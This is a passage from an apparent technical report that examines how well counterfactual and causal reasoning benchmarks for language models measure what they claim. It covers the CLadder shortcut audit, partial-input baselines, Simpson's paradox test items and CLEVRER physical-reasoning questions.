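Scores fell on nearly every altered task, in some arithmetic conditions from almost perfect to almost zero. Models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Familiarity seems to explain this, since bases 8 and 16 are common in computing. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between the original and altered tasks but did not close it.

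Part of such a drop in performance can come from the extra work the altered task requires. To find a note of a melody in an unusual key, a musician may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did well on the ordinary tasks tended to do well on the altered ones, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. These tasks, like other altered-rule tasks, don't test abduction.

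### Premises that conflict with stored knowledge

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) starts with the question of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To reach the intended answer, Italy, a model has to set aside the remembered fact that Paris is in France but still use the remembered fact that the tower is in Paris.

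Their experiment used yes-or-no questions about whether one event causes another. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking scored between 90% and 100% when the prompt stated a fact they had already learned in training, such as that excessive rain causes flooding. They scored 60% to 75% when the prompt added new information, such as that excessive rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. When the prompt contradicted what they had learned, accuracy fell to nearly 50%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score on new information to about 90%, but helped only slightly with contradictions.

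Yamin and colleagues' example of a contradiction has a doubtful answer. The premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The intended answer is presumably "yes", because deserts suit cacti. But heavy rain can also rot a cactus, and nothing in the prompt rules this out. Yamin and colleagues describe the premise as replacing a link in the model's knowledge, but it only adds one. A model that says "no" may have accepted the premise and kept the rest of its knowledge, which is what the Eiffel Tower question requires.

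If the premise reversed the correct answer every time, a model that always relied on stored facts would score 0%, not near 50%. Yamin and colleagues report that the models' responses sometimes followed the stored facts and sometimes the stated ones.

Formal logic leaves less room for dispute about the answer. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) generated arguments from nested categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. They sometimes reversed the order, as in "All felines are cats, and all cats are Siamese, so all felines are Siamese", which is valid but has a false conclusion. They tested 11 models on their own benchmark, CounterLogic, and five other datasets, with instructions to reason from the premises alone. Average accuracy was 72% when the content agreed with facts the models had learned in training and 58% when it conflicted with them.

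The model-by-model comparison covers only valid arguments, so distrusting a false conclusion always leads to the wrong answer. The same distrust would help on invalid arguments. The gap therefore measures how far belief sways a model's answers, and a model with a large gap may still be able to do the logic. Psychologists find the same "belief bias" in people.

Two further results support this reading. Adding steps to the arguments hardly changed the gap, as one would expect if the models could follow the steps. Joishy and colleagues also had models state whether the conclusion was believable before judging the argument. This cut the gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points, although this step gave the models no information about logic. But the gap did depend on the form of the argument. It was small for "if A then B; A; so B" and more than 30 points for "A or B; not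 A; so B", so trouble with negation seems to make the effect of belief worse.

### Fresh news

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called CausalProbe 2024 from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. The training data of the four models they tested ended in August 2023 or earlier. The questions ask for the cause or effect of an event, and the easier and harder versions each have one correct option per question. These are the results for three of the models:

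| Test | Source material | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | Written by ChatGPT | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easier | News from early 2024 | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, harder | News from early 2024 | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues attribute the lower scores on CausalProbe mainly to its newer material, and conclude that models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from their training. But CausalProbe also differs from the other tests in how its questions were written. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, and for the harder version it also invented false cause-and-effect pairs as wrong options. Scores on the harder version are about 6 points lower even though both versions draw on the same articles, so the way questions are written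 can affect scores when the material is equally new.

The results on the older tests also contradict Chi and colleagues' claim that performance falls steadily as the material gets newer. All three models in the table did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE.

Chi and colleagues' check for memorised text is also hard to interpret. It assumes that unfamiliar text contains some words to which the model assigns very low probability. For LLaMA 3, the least probable tenth of the words had an average negative log-likelihood of 16.64 in COPA and 9.03 in the easier CausalProbe questions. A higher number means less probable words, so on this assumption COPA would be the less familiar text. Chi and colleagues instead take the lower number as a sign that the CausalProbe questions are new to the model. The difference may only reflect how the two tests are written.

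New events can still follow familiar patterns. A model that wasn't trained on reports of a particular flood may still have learned how floods affect roads, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included similar events. The protection is also temporary, because training data from later in 2024 could include the articles themselves.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

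*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of questions that share their events and much of their wording but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether rising umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the second is whether the monsoon causes both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question gets the test question wrong.

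The sentence pattern alone could still reveal the answer if the answer to the first kind of question were always "no". Wang and colleagues therefore included other events that reverse the answers. For example, typing practice does improve typing speed during "city budget week", and city budget week causes neither the practice nor the speed.

Models trained only on the final answers did poorly, while models trained on intermediate reasoning steps did better. Adding an irrelevant passage before the written reasoning reduced that advantage. Models trained with a method that gradually removed the written steps were less affected, which suggests that some of the benefit of written reasoning had depended on its wording.

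This design prevents a model from copying answers between similar questions, but not from using remembered facts. Anyone who knows what monsoons do can answer both umbrella questions from memory. The questions are also about general causal relations, so a high score would not show that a model can reason about what would have happened in a past case.

### Forty policies

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested models on real policies whose effects social scientists have studied. It sorted 40 cases by whether the published finding matches what people would expect. One obvious finding is that expanding health insurance increases the use of healthcare, while a counter-intuitive one is that parents collected their children late more often after Israeli daycare centres introduced fines for lateness. Four models answered every case ten times under each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers.

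Overall accuracy was 79.6%, but this includes 14 yes-or-no cases on which the models scored 98.7%. The correct answer to all 14 is "no", so a system that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The other 26 cases are more informative because they ask whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. On these, the models scored 68.2% for obvious cases and 69% for counter-intuitive ones.

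There was no overall drop on counter-intuitive cases. The main finding is that asking a model to think step by step helped by 26.7 points on obvious cases but by only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. He suggests that the models' intuitions influence the reasoning from the start and that later steps only partly overcome them.

The word "not" may explain much of this. The fines increased lateness, so without them lateness would have been lower, and the correct answer is "decrease". A model that has memorized the finding but doesn't reverse it answers "increase". A model that wrongly predicts that fines reduce lateness, and does reverse the effect, also answers "increase". A model that makes both mistakes answers "decrease" and is marked correct.

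By a rough calculation, these slips could produce He's pattern. Suppose models forget the reversal 27% of the time with the plain prompt and 3% of the time when they think step by step. Suppose also that in 14% of counter-intuitive cases they do not know the finding and follow intuition instead. Thinking step by step would then raise their accuracy from 73% to 97% on the other cases, and from 67% to 84% on the counter-intuitive ones. The scores calculated from He's tables are close to these, at about 73% and 97% on the other cases, and 70% and 84% on the counter-intuitive ones. Thinking step by step would help less on counter-intuitive cases partly because it removes some answers that were right only because the two errors cancelled out.

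Errors on obvious cases, where intuition should lead to the right answer, also suggest that the reversal confuses models. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". Asking each model both what the policy did and what would have happened without it would show how many of these errors came from the reversal.

Some models may also have understood "increase" differently. If smoking was already falling before a tobacco-control programme, it would probably have kept falling without the programme, only more slowly. It would then have been lower than before the programme but higher than it actually was. The prompt does not specify which of these two levels to compare with, and He's answer key for the Californian programme is "increase".

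These cases also test interventional knowledge more than counterfactual reasoning. The prompt gives the policy, the country, the year and the outcome to consider, but not how that outcome turned out, so there is nothing observed from which to infer anything about the particular case. The published findings are usually average effects, some of them for the places that adopted the policy. Someone who knows the direction of the average effect can answer by reversing it.

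### A missing skill or a reasonable guess

A model that has never read about the daycare study has good reason to expect fines to reduce lateness. Suppose the expected direction is right for 80 of every 100 policies. Without further information, the best strategy is to predict the expected direction every time, which gives 80% accuracy overall but 0% on the 20 counter-intuitive policies. A system that scored zero on those 20 would not have known the findings, but it would not necessarily have reasoned badly.

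People face the same problem. Three annotators with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine correctly predicted between 63% and 65% of the outcomes in the 40 cases from He. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, scored 94.5% on counter-intuitive cases with three answer options and 94.3% on all three-option cases, so its accuracy did not depend on whether a finding was surprising.

He thinks the models had learned the findings but failed to use them, because accuracy was unrelated to a study's citation count. But He chose only studies prominent enough to be in the training data, which makes any effect of familiarity harder to detect. Citation counts are also only a rough guide to how often a finding appears in that data. Accuracy was lowest on the daycare fines, at 39%, and on laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns, at 38%. Researchers still dispute the effect of the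 handgun laws, as He notes, so an answer marked wrong there may be one that some researchers defend.

Relying on a reasonable prior is much harder to excuse in CounterLogic, because each item supplies everything needed to judge the argument and the model is instructed to ignore whether the statements are true. A model that rejects a valid argument because its conclusion is false has judged the conclusion's truth instead of the argument's validity.

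The policy items could distinguish the explanations if an experimenter also supplied the evidence. One version would give the study's results, such as the number of late collections with and without fines, and tell the model to assume that they are accurate. Another would give the same numbers for an invented policy about which the model has no expectations. For a model that gets the original item wrong, the results would suggest different explanations:

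| Evidence given, invented policy | Evidence given, real policy | Likely explanation of the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A reasonable guess by a model that did not know or recall the finding |
| Right | Wrong | A learned belief that overrides the evidence |
| Wrong | Wrong | Trouble using the evidence or reversing the effect |

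## Testing generated questions for shortcuts

Letting a program write the questions is appealing because no system can have memorised the answer to a question that did not exist when its training ended. The designer supplies causal graphs, sentence templates and a way to draw probabilities at random. The program can then produce new questions for every test and calculate the answers from the same graphs and probabilities.

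The new items still come from the old templates, though. If some feature of the generator's output tends to go with "yes", a system trained on enough of that output can learn the pattern and apply it to new items. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a clear case of this in a benchmark of questions about rooms shown on video. They trained a video model on 10,000 questions that used the benchmark's templates but different scenes. Its benchmark score rose by 20.4 points with the video and almost as much, 18.8 points, without it.

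### CLadder and its ten types of question

CLadder is one of the most widely used generators of causal questions. Zhijing Jin and colleagues released it in 2023, along with 41,748 ready-made items. According to Clarke and colleagues, more than 380 papers have cited it, and more than 20 other studies have tested models on its data. In their October 2026 audit, they examine what a high score on CLadder shows.

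A CLadder item consists of a description of which variables directly affect which, some facts, usually probabilities, and a yes-or-no question, in that order. The ten question types cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. Clarke and colleagues class only three of them as counterfactual: the direct effect, the indirect effect and the "deterministic counterfactual", which is about what would have happened under rules that involve no chance. They put the effect of treatment on the treated on the interventional rung, although many authors call it counterfactual.

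For the audit, they reran the generator and obtained 9,866 new items. They then trained a simple classifier, deleted information that the answer should require, deleted single words, and trained language models on the public items, in that order.

### A classifier that knows no causes

The classifier was a random forest that used the same kind of surface features as the one tested on CounterBench. These features included whether the first probability in the item was larger than the second and whether the text contained strings such as "increase" or "not". None of the features indicated which variable affects which.

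In cross-validation, the forest scored 86.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 81.4% without extended reasoning and 94.7% with it. The table compares the forest with two models that used reasoning.

| Query type | What it asks | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How likely an outcome is overall | 93.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Correlation | Whether two things tend to go together | 90.4% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
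| Explaining away | How two causes are related once their shared effect is known | 92.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Collider bias | Whether a correlation in a selected group shows an effect | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Average treatment effect | What an action does across the population | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Treatment on the treated | What it did for those who received it | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
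| Backdoor adjustment | Which way of comparing cases is sound | 62.2% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Direct effect | The effect that bypasses an intermediate variable | 81.2% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Indirect effect | The effect that passes through it | 81.5% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | What would have happened under fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

Many items about the average treatment effect give the rate of some outcome without the treatment, then the rate with it, and ask whether the treatment will increase the chance of the outcome. The shortcut is to compare the first two numbers and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", which gives the right answer almost every time. Some items contain as many as seven probabilities, but the other five make almost no difference.

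A collider is a variable with two separate causes, and looking only at cases that share its value can create a correlation between the causes. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* has a collider item in which both respiratory issues and broken bones put people in hospital. Someone in hospital without respiratory issues must have another reason to be there, so the two conditions can be correlated among patients even if neither affects the other. The item gives a correlation of −0.01 among hospitalised people, followed by the question "does it mean that respiratory issues does not affect broken bones?"

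For such items, CLadder's generator calculates and prints the correlation but never uses it to set the answer. The answer is always "no" if the question is whether one thing affects the other, and always "yes" if the question is whether it does *not*. The presence or absence of "not" therefore determines the answer, and the forest gets every item right.

This answer key is defensible as causal reasoning, because two causes connected only through a shared effect do not influence each other. But the generator never produces an item in which one cause does affect the other, so the score cannot distinguish a system that understands selection from one that looks for the word "not".

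The wording may also mislead a careful reader. A correlation among hospital patients doesn't *mean* either that there is an effect or that there is none. Someone who takes the question this way would answer "no" to both versions and score about 50% if the two are equally common. Three models in the audit, including Olmo 3.1 32B and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored exactly 50.0% on this type, as a system that always gave the same answer would.

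### Deleting what the answer needs

Clarke and colleagues next tested five frontier models on items with parts deleted. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They then removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, which they say makes the answer impossible to calculate. Accuracy fell further, but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% they expected from guessing.

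They take these results as evidence that the models weren't performing formal causal reasoning. For the graph deletions, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the type of question. Marginal, correlation and explaining-away items, which make up 36% of the set, are associational, so anyone with the right probabilities can answer them without knowing what causes what. Even a perfect causal reasoner would lose little or no accuracy on them when the graph is deleted. Questions about indirect effects often name the intermediate variable, which restores part of the deleted graph. Collider items can still be answered from their wording.

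The deletion matters most for items about the two types of treatment effect, which make up about a quarter of the total. Suppose a system is told only that 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover, and is asked whether the treatment increases the chance of recovery. The answer depends on whether something else, such as how ill the patients were, influenced both who got the treatment and who recovered. The shortened item mentions no such factor, so a system that must answer "yes" or "no" can reasonably assume there is none and answer "yes".

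In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that models can fill gaps of this kind. They gave 12 language models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions, and all 12 scored well above chance. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes relied on silly cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled relevant facts or tried to work out the missing question. On a grade-school science test, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of cases where it answered incorrectly.

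Still, when a graph is present, a causal benchmark ought to catch the mistake of assuming that nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery. A one-word "yes" doesn't show whether the model identified the assumption it was making. A model that answered "yes, if the two groups were otherwise alike" would show more understanding than its score reflects. A forced choice also hides any doubts raised in the model's reasoning. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that most reasoning models raised the possibility early on that a question with a missing premise might be unsolvable, but rarely stuck to it.

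We shouldn't expect 50% accuracy after the other deletions either. Suppose the treated and untreated recovery rates are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. If an item shows only that 90% of treated patients recovered, the hidden rate is probably lower. Someone who guesses that the hidden rate is lower when the visible one is above 50%, and higher when it is below, will be right 75% of the time. CLadder may not draw its probabilities this way, but anyone who reasons from the visible rate can still gain some advantage.

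Some items can also be answered without the deleted probabilities. The deterministic counterfactuals presumably contain none, and the number in a collider item doesn't affect the answer. Together these types make up 14% of the items. A model that matched GPT-5.5 on them and guessed on the rest would score about 6 points above chance overall.

When every probability is removed from a CLadder question, only the story, the graph and the wording remain. A model may then guess by recalling what it knows about the subject or by using patterns in the wording, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between the two. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) gives a more general reason for caution. A shortened item is unlike the model's normal input, so an unchanged answer may reflect how the model handles odd input rather than what it relied on in the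 full item.

### Deleting single words

The third test removed one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and ran GPT-5.2 on each version 100 times. The model always got one marginal item right, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut its accuracy to about zero. On a nearly identical item with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant words raised that to almost 100%.

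Such swings are hard to explain if a model is calculating its answers. The answer to a marginal item is a weighted average of two percentages, as in the "zuph" item described earlier, and doesn't depend on the variables' names.

But GPT-5.2 probably wasn't using extended reasoning in this test. It scored 74.9% on marginal items without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so an item it gets right only 8% of the time would be rare with reasoning. A model that has to answer at once may be unable to do the calculation, and trivial details could then change its answer. This fits guessing better than it fits one of the shortcuts above, because a system that compared two numbers or looked for "not" would ignore the word "hard".

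### Training on the public items

For the last test, Clarke and colleagues chose four open models that had probably never trained on CLadder. Before training on any public items, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% on the new items. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 public items and above 94% after training on 16,000. The training rewarded only the final answer, with no written steps.

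This shows that a model can learn from public items how to answer new ones from the same generator, so generating a fresh test set offers no protection against this kind of contamination. Comparing scores on new and public items, a common check, can't detect it either. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on the new items and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four public sets, which suggests that it hadn't memorised particular items, but a model that had learned the generator's patterns would produce the same result.

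The four models improved at about the same rate, although the largest has roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Clarke and colleagues see this as a sign of shallow learning. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, give that reading some support. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained a smaller and a larger model on a dataset with known shortcuts, and both then scored between 93% and 97% on it. On a second theory-of-mind dataset, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 38.5% to below 33%. On data without shortcuts, the larger model did clearly better.

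Training on answers can also teach a model something legitimate, such as how the benchmark's makers meant an awkward question to be read. A model that learns to answer "yes" when a collider question contains "not" may have learned a shortcut or the intended reading, and its score would be the same in both cases.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the commercial models trained on CLadder data. Copies are widespread in public repositories, and Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style output without being asked. Scores have risen steadily with model release date, which could reflect greater exposure to the data, greater ability, or both.

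### Whether the strong models use these shortcuts

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the high scores most likely come from learned surface patterns. For the models that reason before answering, the results by query type fit this explanation poorly.

On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest scores 48.6%, no better than chance, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scores 94.0%. GPT-5.5 must therefore have solved at least 88% of the items the forest got wrong, even if the forest also missed every item GPT-5.5 missed. Across all ten types, the same calculation gives at least 60%. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score on deterministic counterfactuals from 70.1% to 94.0%. But its largest gain, from 56.9% to 94.5%, was on the collider items, where the forest gets every item right, so the gains alone don't show which method the model used.

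On some question types with simple shortcuts, the forest beats the reasoning models. On the effect of treatment on the treated, where comparing two numbers almost always gives the right answer, the forest scores 99.0% and the two reasoning models in the table score under 89%. A third, GPT-5.2, also scores 88.6%. The three may be missing the same items, perhaps because their answers to a particular kind of question consistently differ from the answer key. A model that used the comparison would have done better. GPT-5.6 Sol scores only 69.7% on the collider items, which should be easiest for a model that had learned CLadder's patterns.

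The generator's code also gives each story in the public "easy" set a consistent direction of effect, so recognising the story is often enough to know the answer. The "hard" set reverses the directions. A model that relied on remembered directions should do much better on one set than the other, but GPT-5.5 scores 94.2% on the easy set and 94.5% on the hard set.

Models don't need to train on CLadder to use the most successful shortcut, which is to compare the outcome rates with and without treatment. Olmo 3.1 32B scored 97.3% on average treatment effect questions before any such training. Most people would try this comparison first, and it is the correct method when nothing else influences both treatment and outcome.

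None of this proves that the reasoning models work through the causal steps. Deterministic counterfactuals may contain patterns that the forest's features don't capture, and *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) found that older models lost about 20% of their accuracy when a counterfactual change was added to CLadder items. The audit shows that a high overall score on CLadder is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but it doesn't show how the best models got their scores.

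Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, drew this distinction for an older task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In many datasets for that task, a classifier could often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. They took examples where this worked and rewrote only the first sentence, the context, so that the correct answer changed. A model that judged by the second sentence alone would have kept giving the old answers. A model trained on the flawed data still got more than 70% of the 600 rewritten examples right for most kinds of change.

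### Why an earlier check missed the pattern

CLadder had passed an earlier test for shortcuts, and Clarke and colleagues report that it was among the least vulnerable benchmarks. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on 19 benchmarks, mostly using counts of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. They set a threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to 60% accuracy on balanced yes-or-no items. Nine benchmarks exceeded it, some by a wide margin. If half of CLadder's answers are "yes", the 86.8% accuracy of Clarke and colleagues' own forest corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74.

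The difference comes from what each classifier can represent. A word counter treats "40%" and "60%" as two unrelated words, so it doesn't capture that one is smaller. It also doesn't capture which came first, unless the two are adjacent.

Adding an input that records which number is larger would not have been enough, because Pacchiardi and colleagues used logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs. When an item gives the untreated rate first and that rate is lower, the answer is "yes" if the question says "increase" and "no" if it says "decrease". If that rate is higher, the answers are reversed. When the four combinations are equally common, neither the order of the numbers nor the verb predicts the answer alone, and no pair of weights gets all four right. A random forest can get them all right by splitting the items by verb and then by order.

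Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme version of this problem. They added a code word to each of the two sentences in an item so that the two words together revealed the answer but neither did alone. A classifier that saw both sentences could answer every item from the code, but one that saw only one sentence could not use it. They also found a natural example, in which a classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time, and adding a single noun from the first raised this to 74.6%. A poor result from a simple classifier therefore rules out only the patterns that the classifier can represent.

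### An item that defeats the comparison

A better way to find out whether a model compares the two stated rates is to write items where doing so gives the wrong answer. Let X be treatment, Y recovery and Z having a mild illness. Half of all patients are mild cases. Of these, 80% take the treatment, compared with 20% of severe cases. For 1,000 patients, the numbers who recover are:

| | Treated | Untreated |
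|---|---|---|
| Mild illness (Z = 1) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Severe illness (Z = 0) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All patients | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Treated patients recover more often by 20 points, so the comparison says that the treatment helps. But it lowers the recovery rate by 10 points among mild cases and by 10 points among severe ones. The treated group does better overall only because most of its members were never very ill. To find the effect of the action, weight the two kinds of patient by how common they are in the whole population:

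P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

The causal effect is −0.10. The effect on the treated is the same here, because the 500 treated patients had a recovery rate of 60% and would have had a rate of 70% without the treatment. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Which figure is right depends on the causal graph. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but Z now means that the patient's fever had gone by the next morning, and a coin toss decided who got the treatment. In this version, the treatment brings down the fever, which helps patients recover. Nothing influences both treatment and recovery, so the effect of the treatment is the full +0.20, and adjusting for Z, as the first story required, would be a mistake.

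This pair tests causal questions the way Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten contexts tested sentences. A model that compares the two overall rates gives the same answer to both items, so it gets one wrong. If the designer deletes the graph and gives the variables neutral names, the table supports both answers, and a model can no longer rely on a reasonable assumption to choose between them. The designer should print the counts, as above, instead of statements like "80% of mild cases take the treatment", because a generator that always states each variable's probability given its causes reveals the direction of the arrows even without the graph.

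A generator that draws its probabilities at random seems to produce few such reversals. They must be rare in CLadder, because the first two probabilities separate the "yes" and "no" answers almost perfectly. The seven-probability items may not offer much protection. A full description of a case like this one takes seven probabilities (one for Z, two for X and four for Y), but if an item begins with the two recovery rates for mild cases, comparing them gives the right direction of the effect. The designer can defeat that shortcut too by letting the effect differ between groups. If 60% of treated severe cases recovered instead of 20%, the treatment would still lower recovery by 10 points in mild cases but raise it by 30 points in severe ones, for an average effect of +0.10.

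### Remedies and what they cost

Some generators randomise features that could hint at the answer. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a generator of logic problems that creates new random names for every item, shuffles the order of the statements and answer options, and flips negations at random. These precautions are easy to apply, but they remove only superficial hints. Jin and colleagues had already replaced CLadder's nouns with nonsense words and seen almost no change in scores, and a shortcut such as comparing two percentages works whatever the nouns are.

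A designer can also delete the items that are easiest to answer by a shortcut. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in the video benchmark with filters they wrote by hand for each question type. The filters relied on statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size was to the average for its category. A trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video, but only from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. However, the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2.3% of the easy ones, so the shortened test measured a different mixture of skills. Deleting every CLadder item that the forest gets right would leave about one item in eight, and no collider items.

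Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator and its output private, so that no model can train on them. They cite a competition between causal inference methods that did this with some success. But outsiders can't check a private answer key. Clarke and colleagues discovered the rule behind the collider items by reading CLadder's public code, and Dai and colleagues found its ambiguous and wrong answers by reading public items. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Olmo would still have scored 97.3% on the average treatment effect if a private generator had used CLadder's templates, because that shortcut doesn't have to be learned from leaked data.

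Their other proposal is to report the score of a simple trained model next to every language model's score. This takes very little computing. A random forest like the one Brown and colleagues use trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. Their more powerful check, which trains a language model on the text of 5,130 questions, takes about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics chip.

Choosing the features takes more thought. The forest's score fell from 86.8% to 76.2% when Clarke and colleagues replaced their hand-picked features with a general-purpose numerical summary of each item's text plus its probabilities. Language models can help with this. Zhong and colleagues had one propose shortcut rules for theory-of-mind datasets, then tested each rule on items it hadn't seen and kept those that beat guessing by at least 20 points. These rules and a check on word statistics together flagged four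 of eight popular datasets. In one of them, a single rule about where an object was when a character left the room was enough to answer 95% of the questions.

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write the whole baseline for each of 36 published prediction tasks in the sciences. Each attempt was a single script with at most 30 minutes to run. The typical baseline achieved 95.5% of the published deep-learning result's improvement over a trivial guess, and on 12 tasks the baseline equalled or beat the published result. On six tasks it achieved less than half of that improvement, and 23 of the 180 attempts produced nothing that could be scored. Journals and benchmarks could therefore require such baselines without adding much work, but a weak baseline would sometimes make a test look safer from shortcuts than it is.

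A strong baseline is also easy to misread. The forest was trained on CLadder's answers, so a language model that hasn't seen them shouldn't be expected to beat its 86.8%. The forest's score is more useful as a warning that particular types of question may be answerable by shortcuts. If CLadder's users had reported its score for each type from the start, they would have given that warning for most of the benchmark. The clearest exceptions would have been the 960 deterministic counterfactuals and the 74 backdoor items, which together make up about a tenth of the test.

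## Questions about images, video and simulated scenes

For questions about moving objects, benchmark designers can get the counterfactual outcome from a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. After making the video, the program reruns the scene with one object removed and records which collisions happen. A system that sees only the video has to work out the masses and velocities the program has stored, unless it can answer the question without them.

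### CLEVRER

*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) credits *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) with founding this line of work. The dataset contains 20,000 generated five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop. A typical counterfactual question is which event will happen without the gray object. The system has to judge up to four possible answers separately, such as the cube hitting the red object.

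Yi and colleagues score these questions in two ways. Per-option accuracy is the share of individual judgements that are correct, so random guessing scores about 50%. Per-question accuracy is the share of questions in which every judgement is correct. Random guessing achieves that one time in sixteen with four options and one time in eight with three.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the World*, tested newer models on 1,000 of the videos, along with their own agent, which builds a simulation of the scene. The first four rows below come from Yi and colleagues and the rest from Zeng and colleagues.

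| System | Input | Per option | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50.1% | 10.3% |
| LSTM, a small trained network | Question only | 53.8% | 3.1% |
| MAC (V+), the best standard model in 2019 | Video | 63.5% | 25.1% |
| NS-DR, with a learned physics predictor | Video | 74.1% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Question only | 50.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Video | 58.4% | 16.6% |
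| GPT-5.5 | Eight frames | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| Simulation-building agent | Video | 90.3% | 75.2% |

The LSTM beat guessing on single options but did much worse than guessing on whole questions. It probably tended to give the same verdict on every option in a question. Yi and colleagues balanced the right and wrong options, so a system that always gives the most common verdict scores 50.2% per option but only 1.0% per question. A per-question score below chance therefore doesn't mean a system has misunderstood the physics.

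The two question-only rows also measure different things. The LSTM was trained on CLEVRER's answers, so it could have learned patterns in them, like the text classifiers described earlier. Gemini had no such training, so its score shows only that the wording and general knowledge aren't enough to answer the questions.

### What a system has to infer from the video

Abduction here means recovering the unseen facts of a scene, such as masses and friction, from the way things moved. Suppose that every object has a mass of 2 or 14. Object A, moving at speed 8, hits a stationary object B head-on, and no energy is lost. The speed of B afterwards is

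v_B = 8 × 2m_A / (m_A + m_B)

If B moves off at speed 2, A must have a mass of 2 and B a mass of 14. How fast would B have moved off if an object of mass 14 had hit it at A's original speed instead? The answer is 8. Without seeing the collision, we couldn't rule out a mass of 2 for B, which would make the answer 14, so this question passes the deletion check. A question about removing A fails it, because B would have stayed still whatever its mass.

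Sometimes the collision doesn't provide enough information to determine the answer. If B had moved off at speed 8, the two masses would have to be equal, but both could be 2 or both could be 14.

Most of CLEVRER's questions resemble the one about removing A. All the objects in CLEVRER have identical physical properties, as *CRIPP-VQA* (Patel, Gokhale and colleagues, 2022) points out, so a system can predict what happens next from their visible positions and velocities. Unless other objects enter late, a designer could cut the video just before the removed object's first collision and the question would still be answerable. In this report's terms, such a question is closer to interventional than counterfactual.

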